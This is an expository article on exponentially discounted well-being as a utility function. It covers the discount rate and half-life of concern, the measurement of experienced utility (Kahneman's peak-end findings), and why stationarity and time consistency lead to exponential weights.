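# Exponentially Discounted Well-Being as a Utility Function, and How the Discount Rate Shifts Choice from the Short Term to the Long Term

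## The model and its one constant

Exponential discounting is a rule for comparing actions whose good and bad effects fall at different times. An agent who follows it gives every future moment a weight, which shrinks by the same proportion with each further day or year of delay. The agent then takes the action with the largest weighted sum of well-being. Economists and policy-makers use the rule to model saving, investment and other choices over time. It has one adjustable number, the discount rate, and lowering it shifts the agent's choices from the short term toward the long term.

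Suppose a woman can spend a free week on a holiday or a training course. The holiday would raise her well-being by 10 points a day for seven days, on an arbitrary scale, and have no effect afterwards. The course would have no effect that week, but a year later it would get her a better job, which would raise her well-being by 1 point a day for a further year. If timing is ignored, the course is worth 365 points and the holiday 70. Many people would still choose the holiday. In this model, they do so because they discount later well-being so heavily that the course is worth less to them now than the holiday.

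### The formula

Write w(t) for the well-being signal: how well things are going for the agent at time t, as a number per unit of time, with t = 0 standing for now. The signal is a rate, like a speed, so 10 points a day kept up for half a day comes to 5 points. Multiply the signal at each delay t by the weight e^(−ρt), where e is the constant 2.718... and ρ (rho) is the discount rate, and add up the products over the whole future. The result is the discounted total:

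U(ρ) = ∫₀^∞ w(t) e^(−ρt) dt

The integral adds up well-being over very thin slices of time, giving each slice less weight the further it is from now. At t = 0 the weight is 1, so the present counts in full. The agent calculates U(ρ) for each available action and takes the action with the highest value.

The exponent ρt must be a pure number, so ρ has the unit "per unit of time". A rate of 0.693 per year is the same as 0.0019 per day, so a figure for ρ is meaningless without its unit. A small rate is roughly the fraction by which the weight falls in each unit of time, so at 0.02 per year the weight falls by about 2 per cent with each year of delay.

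Most people find a length of time easier to picture than a rate. The half-life of concern is the delay at which well-being counts half as much as it does now. Setting e^(−ρt) equal to ½ gives a half-life of ln 2 / ρ, or roughly 0.693/ρ. After two half-lives, well-being counts a quarter as much as now, and after ten it counts less than a thousandth as much. The time constant, 1/ρ, is about 1.44 half-lives, and the weight at that delay is 1/e, about 37 per cent. The time constant also equals the area under the weight curve, so a constant signal that lasts for ever has the same discounted total as one counted in full for a period of 1/ρ and then ignored. In that sense 1/ρ is the length of the agent's horizon, though the actual weights decline gradually, with no cutoff.

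The table gives the weight left after each of four delays, for agents with half-lives of a day, a year and thirty years (a month is 30 days here and a year is 365).

| Half-life of concern | Rate ρ, per year | Time constant 1/ρ | After a day | After a month | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 253 | 1.44 days | 0.5 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁹ |
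| One year | 0.693 | 1.44 years | 0.998 | 0.945 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| Thirty years | 0.0231 | 43.3 years | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.794 |

With a half-life of a day, well-being a month from now counts about a billionth as much as well-being today, and no ordinary benefit is large enough to make up for that. If the half-life is thirty years, it counts almost as much as well-being today.

For the woman with the free week, a half-life of one day gives the holiday a discounted total of 14.3 points and the course about 10⁻¹¹⁰. With a half-life of one year, the totals are 69.5 and 132, and with thirty years they are 70 and 353. Her well-being signal under each action is the same in all three cases, so the change in ρ alone switches her choice from the holiday to the course.

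### Rate and factor

Much of the literature divides time into periods, such as years, and replaces the integral with a sum. Each period of delay multiplies the weight by a fixed number, the discount factor δ, so well-being k periods away has weight δ^k. For periods of length one, δ = e^(−ρ). A half-life of one year gives an annual factor of 0.5, and a half-life of thirty years gives 0.977.

Another widely used convention treats the discount rate like a yearly compound interest rate. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of research on choice over time, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) write the weight as (1/(1 + ρ))^k. Their ρ equals e^r − 1, where r is the continuous rate. The two rates are nearly equal for patient agents (0.0234 compound against 0.0231 continuous in the bottom row of the table) but differ more for impatient ones. A half-life of one year corresponds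 to a continuous rate of 69 per cent a year and a compound rate of 100 per cent.

A large discount rate means that the future counts for little, while a large discount factor means that it counts for much. An agent who does not discount has a rate of zero and a factor of one. The terms and symbols in published papers are not a reliable guide to which is meant. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2024), in *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in Continuous Time*, write the weight as e^(−λt) and call λ a "discount factor", although a larger λ reduces the weight on the future. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) uses ρ for the factor. A safe way to tell them apart is to check whether the weight on next year rises or falls as the number increases.

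The time constant has a counterpart in discrete time. *Rationally Biased Learning* assumes an agent whose life has the same chance of ending in every period. The expected undiscounted sum of the agent's payoffs equals the discounted sum over an infinite future, and the mean lifetime is δ/(1 − δ) periods, where δ is the discount factor. A factor of 0.95 gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods. The continuous formula gives nearly the same result, 1/(−ln 0.95) ≈ 19.5 periods.

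### Comparing totals at different rates

Totals discounted at different rates are on different scales. A signal of 1 point a day forever has a total of 1/ρ, which is 1.44 points for the agent with a half-life of a day and about 15,800 for the agent with a half-life of thirty years. Both agents get 1 point a day, so the second is not better off even though its total is about eleven thousand times larger.

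Multiplying by ρ removes the distortion. In the normalised total,

ρU(ρ) = ∫₀^∞ w(t) ρe^(−ρt) dt,

the weights ρe^(−ρt) add up to exactly one, so the result is a weighted average of the signal, in points per day like the signal itself. A constant signal of 1 point a day now scores 1 at every rate. At any given rate the ranking of actions stays as it was, because every total has been multiplied by the same positive number.

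With a half-life of a day, the holiday's normalised total is 9.9 points a day, close to the full 10, because nearly all the weight falls inside the holiday week. With a half-life of a year, it is 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the course. With a half-life of thirty years, both totals are tiny (0.004 for the holiday and 0.022 for the course) because a week or a year of extra well-being is a small part of such a long horizon.

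The share of the weight that falls within the first t years is 1 − e^(−ρt), which comes to half within one half-life, 63 per cent within one time constant and 95 per cent within three. Bastianello and Vergopoulos use this share to measure subjective probability. They imagine a bet that pays $10 at every moment for ever if some event occurs, and nothing otherwise, and ask how long a sure stream of $10 would have to last to be equally attractive. If the answer is t, the person's probability for the event is 1 − e^(−ρt). For example, someone with a half-life of thirty years who answers "thirty years" gives the event a probability of one half.

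In discrete time, mathematicians call the normalised total the Abel mean. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) recalls a classical theorem about sequences without negative terms. If the Abel mean of such a sequence approaches a limit as the discount rate goes to zero, the plain average of its first n terms approaches the same limit as n grows. The normalised total of a very patient agent is therefore close to the long-run average of the signal, where such an average exists. However, that limit can fail to distinguish between actions. The holiday and the course both have a long-run average of zero because their effects end, yet the course has the higher discounted total at every low positive rate.

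### When the total is finite

Well-being summed over an endless future can be infinite, and two infinite totals cannot be ranked by size. A positive discount rate keeps the total finite as long as the signal w(t) stays within fixed limits. If w(t) stays between −M and M, then U(ρ) lies between −M/ρ and M/ρ.

If a signal grows without limit, its total may be infinite, because the growth offsets the shrinking weight. If w(t) = e^(gt), the total is 1/(ρ − g) when the growth rate g is below ρ, and infinite when g equals or exceeds ρ. At the rate of 0.0231 per year from the bottom row of the table, a constant signal of 1 point a year totals 43 points. If the signal starts at 1 and grows at 2 per cent a year, the total is about 322, and at 3 per cent it is infinite. More generally, the total is finite whenever the size of the signal stays below some fixed multiple of e^(gt) with g smaller than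 ρ.

At a discount rate of zero, even a constant signal has an infinite total. Ramsey (1928) met this problem in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* because he gave all dates equal weight in most of his analysis. He therefore assumed a highest obtainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and added up the amount by which enjoyment falls short of it. That sum can be finite, and the best plan minimizes it.

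### Only the difference between two actions counts

Suppose the woman's life apart from the holiday or the course adds 20 points a day. With a half-life of a year, this adds 10,532 points to both totals, which become 10,601 for the holiday and 10,663 for the course. The gap is still 62 points. Anything the two actions have in common adds equally to both totals, so it cancels when we compare them. We can therefore rank them using only the difference signal Δw(t), which is the well-being signal under one action minus the signal under the other, by checking whether its discounted total is positive or negative. For the course against the holiday, Δw is −10 points a day for a week, zero until the end of the first year, and +1 point a day during the second.

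Adding the background changes the ratio of the totals but not the gap between them, and only the gap matters for the choice. The course's total is nearly twice the holiday's without the background, but less than one per cent higher with it.

The cancellation holds for well-being but need not hold for money. Frederick and colleagues give the example of an offer to pay $5,000 today and receive $10,000 in five years. In the standard model, a person judges the offer by working out how it would change her spending in every future period. Losing $5,000 hurts more in a year when she has little to spend, so her existing plans affect Δw. Once she knows Δw, she can rank the options without considering those plans again. Frederick and colleagues find this procedure compelling as a standard but doubt that people follow it, since many have no settled plans and few would recompute them for every choice.

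### Ramsey and Samuelson

Ramsey wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save. He defined the rate of enjoyment as the utility of consumption minus the disutility of labour, and added it up over time. Although he thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments, he also worked out the case of a constant discount rate. In his example, utility now is twice as desirable as utility a hundred years later and four times as desirable as utility two hundred years later. This is in effect a half-life of a hundred years, or a ρ of about 0.007 per year.

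He also separated the discount rate for utility from the rate for money. Anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r must value an extra £1 now and an extra £(1 + r) in a year equally, because she can swap one for the other. Her discount rate for utility can be quite different, since an extra pound is worth less to her in years when she spends more.

Paul Samuelson gave the model its familiar form in a five-page article in 1937. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he was trying to measure utility and used choice over time as a way to do it. In his thought experiment, a person receives a sum of money, spends it over a fixed period and earns interest on whatever is left. If she maximises an integral of discounted utility, the extra utility she gets from a little more spending at time t must be proportional to e^((π − r)t), where π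 is her discount rate and r the interest rate. An observer who knows both rates can infer her utility function from how she spreads her spending over time. Samuelson suggested finding π experimentally by varying the interest rate until she spends at a steady pace, at which point the two rates are equal.

He wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such an integral. He also warned against treating the result as a measure of welfare, in a sentence quoted by Frederick and colleagues: "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Economists adopted the formula anyway, to describe behaviour and to judge public policy, and they commonly read its utility term as the person's well-being at each date. Within a few decades, according to the philosophical paper *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*,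 many of them had come to regard exponential discounting as the only rational way to discount.

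## What the well-being signal measures and when it can be added up

The formula for U(ρ) takes the well-being signal w(t) as given, so someone has to assign a number to each moment, and adding those numbers has to make sense. This requires a scale on which a rise from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a rise from 9 to 10, and the same rise is worth as much in ten years as today, before the discount weight is applied. Ranking moments from worst to best is not enough. With a half-life of concern of one year, the woman choosing between a holiday and a training course gave the holiday 69.5 points and the course 132. Squaring the score of each moment keeps her moments in the same order, because none is negative, but the holiday then counts 100 points a day while the better job still counts 1. The totals become 695 and 132, so she chooses the holiday instead of the course.

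### The zero point

Doubling every well-being score does not change how the actions rank. Adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking either if the agent lives equally long under every action, because each action's total then changes by the same amount. If some actions lead to a longer life than others, adding a constant can change the ranking.

Suppose a man who discounts future well-being with a half-life of thirty years must choose between two treatments. One gives him ten active years and the other twenty frail ones. On a questionnaire scale from 0 to 10, he rates an active year 9 and a frail year 6. The table shows the discounted totals for two choices of zero point, with the ratings used as points per year.

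| Level that counts as zero | Ten active years | Twenty frail years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the bottom of the questionnaire | 80.4 | 96.1 | The longer life |
| 5, the middle of the questionnaire | 35.7 | 16.0 | The shorter life |

His feelings about every moment are the same in both rows. With the zero at the bottom, no year of life can count against living longer, however bad it is. With the zero in the middle, a frail year is worth only 1 point. The treatments tie when the zero is at about 2.2. At a half-life of one year, the second decade has almost no weight, and he takes the ten active years wherever the zero is on the questionnaire. An error in placing the zero therefore matters most for patient agents.

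After death the signal is zero, so a living moment should score zero when it adds nothing to the value of the life. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, define zero by feeling, as the state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They compare it with temperature. If someone puts each hand in a pail of warm water, one pail warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands even though the water temperatures differ.

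A neutral feeling may still be the wrong zero for choices about length of life. Someone may want an extra year without pleasure or pain, perhaps to finish a book, and for her the zero lies below neutral. The zero may also change over time. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, imagines a woman who becomes rich enough for caviar and then enjoys tuna less. The signal can record that change. But if she now calls "neutral" a state she would once have called pleasant, her old and new scores are on different scales. Kahneman and colleagues assume a constant scale and concede that the assumption probably fails between infancy and adulthood.

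Reducing each moment to a single number is also a simplification. Kahneman, in *Objective happiness* (1999), accepts that good and bad feelings seem to come from separate systems that can be active at once, but still finds one value per moment useful. The formula also measures time by the clock, although a dull hour can feel longer than an absorbing one. *Welfare and felt duration*, a philosophical working paper, argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that felt length affects how good or bad an experience is for the person having it, even though the idea seems natural.

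### From Bentham to a theorem

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham used "utility" for pleasure and pain. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that records a person's level of pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. He measured happiness between two dates as the area between this curve and the zero line, which is the undiscounted integral of w(t). For society, he took the ultimate good to be the maximum of a triple integral over pleasure, individuals and time, according to *A Brief Survey of the History of the Calculus of Variations*.

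Later economists mostly stopped trying to measure pleasure and inferred utility from choices instead. Kahneman, a psychologist, and his co-authors returned to Bentham's sense of the word and separated several meanings of "utility". Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, measured by the person's report at the time or by bodily signs. Remembered utility is how the person later judges a whole episode. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in the person's choices. In their example, a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. The toasters differ greatly in instant utility but have equal decision utility, because he forgets the shock each time and is indifferent between them every morning.

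Kahneman and colleagues then ask how to value an extended episode, given the instant utility of every moment in it. They call this value total utility and propose three conditions:

1. Joining a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Raising instant utility at some moments never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

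They prove that, given some technical assumptions such as continuity, these conditions hold exactly when episodes are ranked by the integral of v(u(t)) over time, where u(t) is instant utility and v is a function that never decreases, with v(0) = 0. The well-being signal w(t) is then v(u(t)).

The theorem starts with an order of moments and a zero, and uses duration to derive a scale on which differences are meaningful. In Mitrouchev's example, an observer judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, so v(−5) is twice v(−3), even though the original scores are not in that ratio. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, use time in the same way and compare it to the role of chance in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which measures decision utility from choices between gambles. Fryxell (2019), in *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, starts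 from a person's preferences over experiences and also arrives at an integral, but of the intensity of preference at each instant.

If differences in instant utility are already meaningful, no conversion is necessary. Kahneman and colleagues express this as a fourth condition, that adding the same constant to the instant utility of two episodes for the same length of time leaves their ranking unchanged. Together with the first two conditions, this implies that ranking episodes by total utility means ranking them by the plain integral of u(t).

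The proof of the main theorem divides a long stretch of time into three or more equal periods and starts with episodes whose level is constant within each period. By condition 3, the ranking of what happens in some periods does not depend on what happens in the others. A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then gives a sum with one term per period, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + ... + Vₙ(xₙ), where xᵢ is the level in period i. By condition 1, a spell of pleasure surrounded by neutral time is worth the same whichever period it falls in, so all the terms are the same function. As the periods get shorter, the sum becomes an integral.

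Condition 1 therefore rules out discounting. For an agent that discounts with a half-life of one year, placing a neutral year before a painful hour halves the weight of the pain, but under condition 1 it makes no difference. If the terms in the sum may differ from period to period, the theory allows a discount weight but does not justify one or specify its shape. The 1997 theory does not include the factor e^(−ρt), and Kahneman and colleagues argue against adding it, partly because discounting favours actions that bring immediate benefits and long-term harm.

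Mitrouchev objects that a person may have his own reasons for weighting some hours more than others. His example is a man who cares more about an evening with his cat than about getting up for work. That man seems to care about what he is doing rather than when he does it. If so, the scores should reflect the difference, and the moments can keep equal weights.

### What people remember and choose

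The discounted model assumes that the agent's choices follow from her signal. Kahneman et al. (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, tested this by having 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, during which the experimenter let the water warm gradually to 15°C without telling the participants. Each person did both trials, one with each hand, and half did the short one first. They then chose which trial to repeat, and 69 per cent chose the long one.

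The long trial contains all the pain of the short one, plus another half minute of pain. Since the weight e^(−ρt) is positive at every delay, the extra pain lowers the discounted total at any discount rate, so impatience cannot explain choosing the long trial. A pleasant aftermath does not explain it either, because relief was stronger after the short trial.

Participants' memory of the pain explains their choice better. They rated their pain from 0 to 14 throughout each trial. For 21 of them, the rating fell by at least two points in the last half-minute of the long trial, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these chose to repeat that trial. Five of the other 11, who felt little improvement, also chose it. This fits what Kahneman and colleagues call the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last, and that its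 length hardly matters. If the worst pain came at the 60-second mark, that average for the 21 participants is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. In a repeat of the experiment with 37 new participants, who did not rate their pain during the trials, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer. In unpublished experiments, people who compared written profiles of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. People agree that more pain is worse when they can see the comparison, but they do not make that comparison when choosing between two memories.

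The researchers also ran a test outside the laboratory, using colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that was often painful. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the procedure as a whole. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. The overall judgement correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with duration.

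Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, followed this with a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. On a 10-point scale, this group's pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7, against 2.5 for the others, and they later rated the total discomfort at 4.4, against 4.9. About 53 per cent of this group returned for another colonoscopy over the following years, against 48 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after an adjustment for the patients' medical history and findings.

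The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves how patients remember a procedure, but weaker evidence about duration. The extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and average pain multiplied by average duration is about the same in both groups. The peak-end rule also predicted memory less well here. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with final pain and, again, almost none with duration (0.10). These patients seem to have remembered something closer to the average of the signal than to its integral.

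Together, the experiments count against the model as a description of how people choose, at least for short episodes they undergo passively. They do not refute the integral as a measure of how much a person suffered. Choosing the long trial counts as a mistake only if extra pain makes an episode worse, which follows from conditions 1 and 2 alone. The full integral also depends on condition 3, which the experiments did not test.

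The longer colonoscopy can even be the better choice under the model. If a better memory of the procedure brings a patient back for screening and the doctor finds a cancer early, the gain in her discounted total may far outweigh the extra minute of discomfort. The difference signal Δw(t) has to include such later effects. Few episodes leave the rest of a life unchanged, so an integral that stops when the episode ends will often miss part of the effect.

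### Valuing each moment separately

Condition 3, a form of separability, requires that the better of two alternatives for one stretch of time stays better whatever happens before and after it. This is plainly false for activities. As Kahneman and colleagues point out, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They keep the condition by applying it to instant utility instead. If tennis has made the person tired, the walk feels worse, and the afternoon's scores already include that effect.

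Mitrouchev finds this reply unconvincing. He gives the example of a man who plays football and then has a beer, scoring the game at 6 and the beer at 7. If the man drinks first, he scores the beer at 5 and the game at −3, because he is running on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2, so Mitrouchev concludes that order matters and that separability can be safely assumed only for episodes far enough apart. But he reaches those totals by adding the scores. His example shows that the order of events changes the signal, and Kahneman and colleagues accept that. To refute them, he would need two sequences with the same scores in a different order and a reason to think one of them better.

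The signal can account for anticipation, memory and adaptation in the same way. Dread lowers w(t) before an operation, fond memories raise it after a holiday, and the pleasure of a new car fades as the owner gets used to it. In some models, today's well-being depends on future well-being itself, which changes how the agent discounts. The drawback is that events no longer have fixed values. The value of a beer depends on what comes before and after it, and ten activities can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Separability also becomes impossible to test if an economist infers w(t) from choices and adjusts it whenever order seems to matter. An independent measure of the signal, such as the ratings in the cold-water experiment, avoids this problem.

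In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins blissfully and ends in misery. He thinks most people would judge the first life better, even if both contain equal sums of momentary well-being. Exponential discounting favors the second. Suppose the signal rises steadily from 0 to 10 points a year over eighty years in one life, and falls from 10 to 0 in the other. Without discounting, each life totals 400 points. Viewed from birth with a half-life of thirty years, the rising life totals 129 points and the falling one 236.

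One could reverse that ranking by giving later years more weight, but Velleman does not think timing is what matters. He imagines a politician who must choose, knowing nothing else about his life, whether to have ten successful years in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent to the timing but would care whether the success came as the reward of a long struggle or the prelude to a fall. In another of Velleman's examples, ten troubled years of marriage lead either to divorce and a happy second marriage or to happiness in the first. The person is equally well off on every day of both lives, but in the second version the bad years were the foundation of the later happiness. No discount function can distinguish these two lives, because w(t) is identical in both.

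A defender of the integral can reply that a life's story affects how well things are going at particular moments. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* distinguishes two senses of a life's shape and defends this claim for one of them. Happiness that grew out of hard years would then have a higher w(t) than the same feeling after a fresh start. But w(t) could no longer be measured from the person's state at the time. Two women who feel alike on the same day would have different scores because of their pasts, and Edgeworth's machine could not detect the difference. Velleman's judgement that the lives differ in value is an intuition, and he accepts that some people will not share it. Those who do must give up either the integral or the idea that w(t) records only how a moment feels.

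Kahneman moved away from adding up feelings. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives, which they judge by what they remember and the story they tell.

### Felt happiness and flow utility

Flow utility is the quantity that economists discount and add up. In *Utility and Happiness*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Kimball and Willis (2023) argue that felt happiness is different from flow utility. Real income per head in the United States rose greatly over fifty years, while the share of people calling themselves very happy fell slightly. Kimball and Willis doubt that many people would trade their lives for the lives people led fifty years earlier, and take this as a sign that utility rose. They also cite a study in which lottery winners, less than a year after winning, were only slightly more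 satisfied with life than other people.

On their account, happiness has two parts. Elation is a short-lived response to news about how one's life as a whole will go. Baseline mood lasts longer, and people want it as one good among others, like health or entertainment.

Their simplest example makes mood in each year equal to the change in flow utility since the year before. Suppose flow utility rises permanently from 5 to 8 points a year. Mood is 3 in the first year and 0 in every later one. For an agent with a half-life of thirty years, the improvement adds about 131 points to the discounted sum of flow utility but only 3 to the discounted sum of mood. Over an endless future, the two sums nevertheless rank plans identically. With discount factor δ,

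total mood = (1 − δ) × total flow utility − last year's flow utility,

and the agent can no longer change last year. In a finite life the agreement breaks down, because an agent who maximises total mood has an extra reason to consume just before death. At a discount rate of zero the yearly changes cancel, leaving the final level of flow utility minus the initial one. Such an agent would sacrifice every other year for a good last one.

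Kimball and Willis define utility by what people would choose if they were well informed and had thought carefully. They point out that people knowingly give up good moods for their children or their ambitions. Their definition does not treat these sacrifices as mistakes, but it makes the model harder to test, because the well-being signal is then derived from choices, the same kind of evidence the model is meant to explain. Kahneman and colleagues wanted a separate measure for this reason, though they restrict their theory to cases where someone has first judged that experienced pleasure and pain are the right standard.

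The two approaches can lead to different interpretations of the same data. Schkade and Kahneman found that students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with life, although both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied with aspects such as the climate. They suggested that some people might move to California in the mistaken belief that it would make them happier. Kimball and Willis reply that people may have good reasons to move even if their mood soon returns to its old level. They propose looking at regret, since people who moved because of an illusion should, on average, regret the move.

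## Why the weight is exponential

Well-being can be added up over time with many different weights on delay. The weight could stay at 1 for ten years and then drop to zero, or fall steeply for a week and hardly at all afterwards. Only the exponential curve satisfies stationarity, which means that the ranking of two delayed outcomes stays the same when both are delayed further by the same amount. If a woman prefers 10 points of well-being in a year to 8 points now, she must also prefer 10 points in eleven years to 8 points in ten.

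### From stationarity to the formula

Suppose she multiplies well-being at delay t by a discount function D(t), which starts at 1 and declines continuously without reaching zero. She finds 9 points now exactly as good as 10 points in a year, so D(1) = 0.9. By stationarity, she must also find 9 points in a year exactly as good as 10 points in two years. Those 9 points are worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 now, so D(2) × 10 = 8.1 and D(2) = 0.81, which is the square of D(1).

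The same reasoning works for any two delays. By definition, she is indifferent between D(t) points now and 1 point at delay t. Now move both further away by s. The D(t) points are worth D(s)D(t), the single point is worth D(t + s), and she must still be indifferent. So

D(t + s) = D(t)D(s).

If the weight after one year is δ, the equation gives δ² for two years and δⁿ for n years. The weight after six months must be √δ, because its square is the weight after a year. The same reasoning gives D(t) = δ^t for every rational number of years t, and because D is continuous, the formula holds for all other delays too. Setting ρ = −ln δ turns δ^t into e^(−ρt). A single number therefore determines the whole curve. For example, if the weight after a year is 0.9, it must be 0.949 after six months and 0.349 after ten years.

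The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) applied stationarity to whole sequences of periods. In his version, as Schwarz gives it in the blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*, anyone who prefers the sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, ... to Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, ... also prefers Z, X₁, X₂, X₃, ... to Z, Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, .... If the agent adds up weighted well-being, the shared first item Z cancels, and every other item comes one period later. The weights D(1), D(2), D(3), ... must then rank all sequences exactly as D(0), D(1), D(2), ... do. This requires each weight to be the same multiple, δ, of the one before, so the weights are 1, δ, δ² and so on.

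Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein (1982) worked with single dated outcomes, such as $100 in a week. Four of their five axioms give a well-defined utility function u, and the fifth is stationarity, as the philosopher Callender (2021) explains in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*. Fishburn and Rubinstein prove that the agent then ranks an outcome x at date t by δ^t u(x), and that any δ between 0 and 1 works with a suitable u. For example, if δ^t u(x) ranks a set of good outcomes correctly, so does (δ²)^t u(x)², which has twice the discount rate, because squaring preserves the order of positive numbers. Choices between single outcomes therefore cannot reveal ρ by themselves. To find ρ, an observer also needs either a well-being scale on which differences are meaningful or choices between sequences in which several outcomes add up.

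### A constant chance that everything ends

A constant risk that life will end, like the one in *Rationally Biased Learning*, produces the same exponential weight even if the agent is not impatient. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that everything she cares about ends, whatever she does. The chance that this does not happen within t years is 0.99^t, which equals e^(−0.01005t). Well-being due in t years arrives with that probability, so its expected contribution is w(t)e^(−0.01005t). Her effective discount rate is therefore 0.01005 per year. Well-being ten years away counts 90 per cent as much as well-being now, and the half-life of concern is 69 years.

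In continuous time, a constant hazard h removes a fraction h dt of the remaining survival probability S in each short interval dt. So dS/dt = −hS, and S(t) = e^(−ht). Surviving the first t years does not change the chance of surviving another s, so S(t + s) = S(t)S(s), which is the same equation that stationarity produced. If the agent is also impatient, the two weights multiply and the rates add, so an impatience of 2 per cent and a hazard of 1 per cent give a discount rate of 3 per cent.

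In his 1871 formula for spreading a good over time, the economist William Stanley Jevons multiplied the good's marginal utility in each period by a probability and by a separate factor for impatience. He thought a person of "perfect good sense and foresight" would drop the impatience factor and keep the probability.

The derivation fails if the hazard changes over time or depends on what the agent does. Someone deciding whether to wear a seat belt is choosing h, so she cannot treat it as a fixed part of her discount rate. An adult's risk of death also rises with age. Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, accept mortality as a good reason to discount but see no reason for the rate to be constant.

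### Strotz and the abandoned plan

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked when a person who keeps re-evaluating a plan will carry it out. He considered an agent who applies the same discount function at every date, measuring delays from that date. Callender gives an example in which the weight is 1 for the present and 0.5 for both next week and the week after. Offered $100 in one week or $110 in two, a person with these weights values them at 50 and 55, so she plans to wait for the $110. A week later, the $100 is available immediately and she values it at 100, while the $110 is still a week away and she values it at 55. She abandons her plan and takes the $100, although she has learned nothing new and her tastes are the same.

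With a constant factor of 0.5 a week, she would choose the $100 both times, because its value is 50 against 27.50 at first and 100 against 55 later. Ekeland and colleagues show why this holds in general. At date T, an exponential agent gives well-being at date t the weight e^(−ρ(t−T)), which equals e^(ρT) × e^(−ρt). Every total is multiplied by the same factor e^(ρT), so the ranking doesn't change. For a discount function D to preserve all rankings, D(T + s) must be a fixed multiple of D(s) at every s. Setting s = 0 shows that the multiple is D(T), which leads back to D(T + s) = D(T)D(s). Only exponential weights satisfy this equation, including a constant weight, where the rate is zero.

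If the weight is not exponential, how often an agent reverses her ranking of two sequences depends on the weight's shape. Anchugina (2017), in *One-Switch Discount Functions*, studies how such a ranking changes when both sequences are delayed by the same σ. If the weight is a sum of two exponentials with rates a and b, the gap between the totals is αe^(−aσ) + βe^(−bσ). Dividing by the positive factor e^(−aσ) leaves α + βe^(−(b−a)σ), which only rises or only falls as σ grows, so the gap changes sign at most once. Anchugina proves the same for weights of the form (1 + ct)e^(−rt). An agent who restarts either kind of weight at each date therefore reverses a given ranking at most once as the two sequences approach.

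A dealer can exploit a single reversal. Suppose the woman in the example holds a claim to $100 in a week. The dealer charges her a small fee to exchange it for $110 in two weeks, and a week later charges another fee to exchange it back. She ends up with her $100, minus both fees. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the threat of such losses and the appeal of the axioms of Koopmans and others made exponential discounting look like a requirement of rationality.

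### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz's agent uses the same discount function at every date. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) treats this as a separate condition, called time invariance. The three choices below show how it relates to stationarity and time consistency. Each is between a payment and a larger one a week later.

| Choice | When she decides | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
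|---|---|---|---|
| Near pair, today | Today | Today | In one week |
| Far pair, today | Today | In four weeks | In five weeks |
| Far pair, once it is near | In four weeks | That day | A week later |

Under stationarity, she gives the same answer today for the near pair and the far pair. Under time consistency, she gives the same answer for the far pair today and in four weeks. Under time invariance, her answer for the far pair in four weeks, when it has become near, is the same as her answer for the near pair today. If any two of these properties hold for all amounts and delays, so does the third. Someone whose answers today differ for the near and far pairs will therefore break her plans if her preferences are time invariant, but may keep them if they are not.

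Halevy put all three choices to first-year students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and made similar choices with amounts around $10. He analysed 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in a second version with different incentives. More than half were time consistent, but only three quarters of the consistent students were also stationary. About half of the inconsistent students were stationary, so they changed their minds for some reason other than the shape of their discount function. Halevy suggests that one reason could be an unexpected need for cash.

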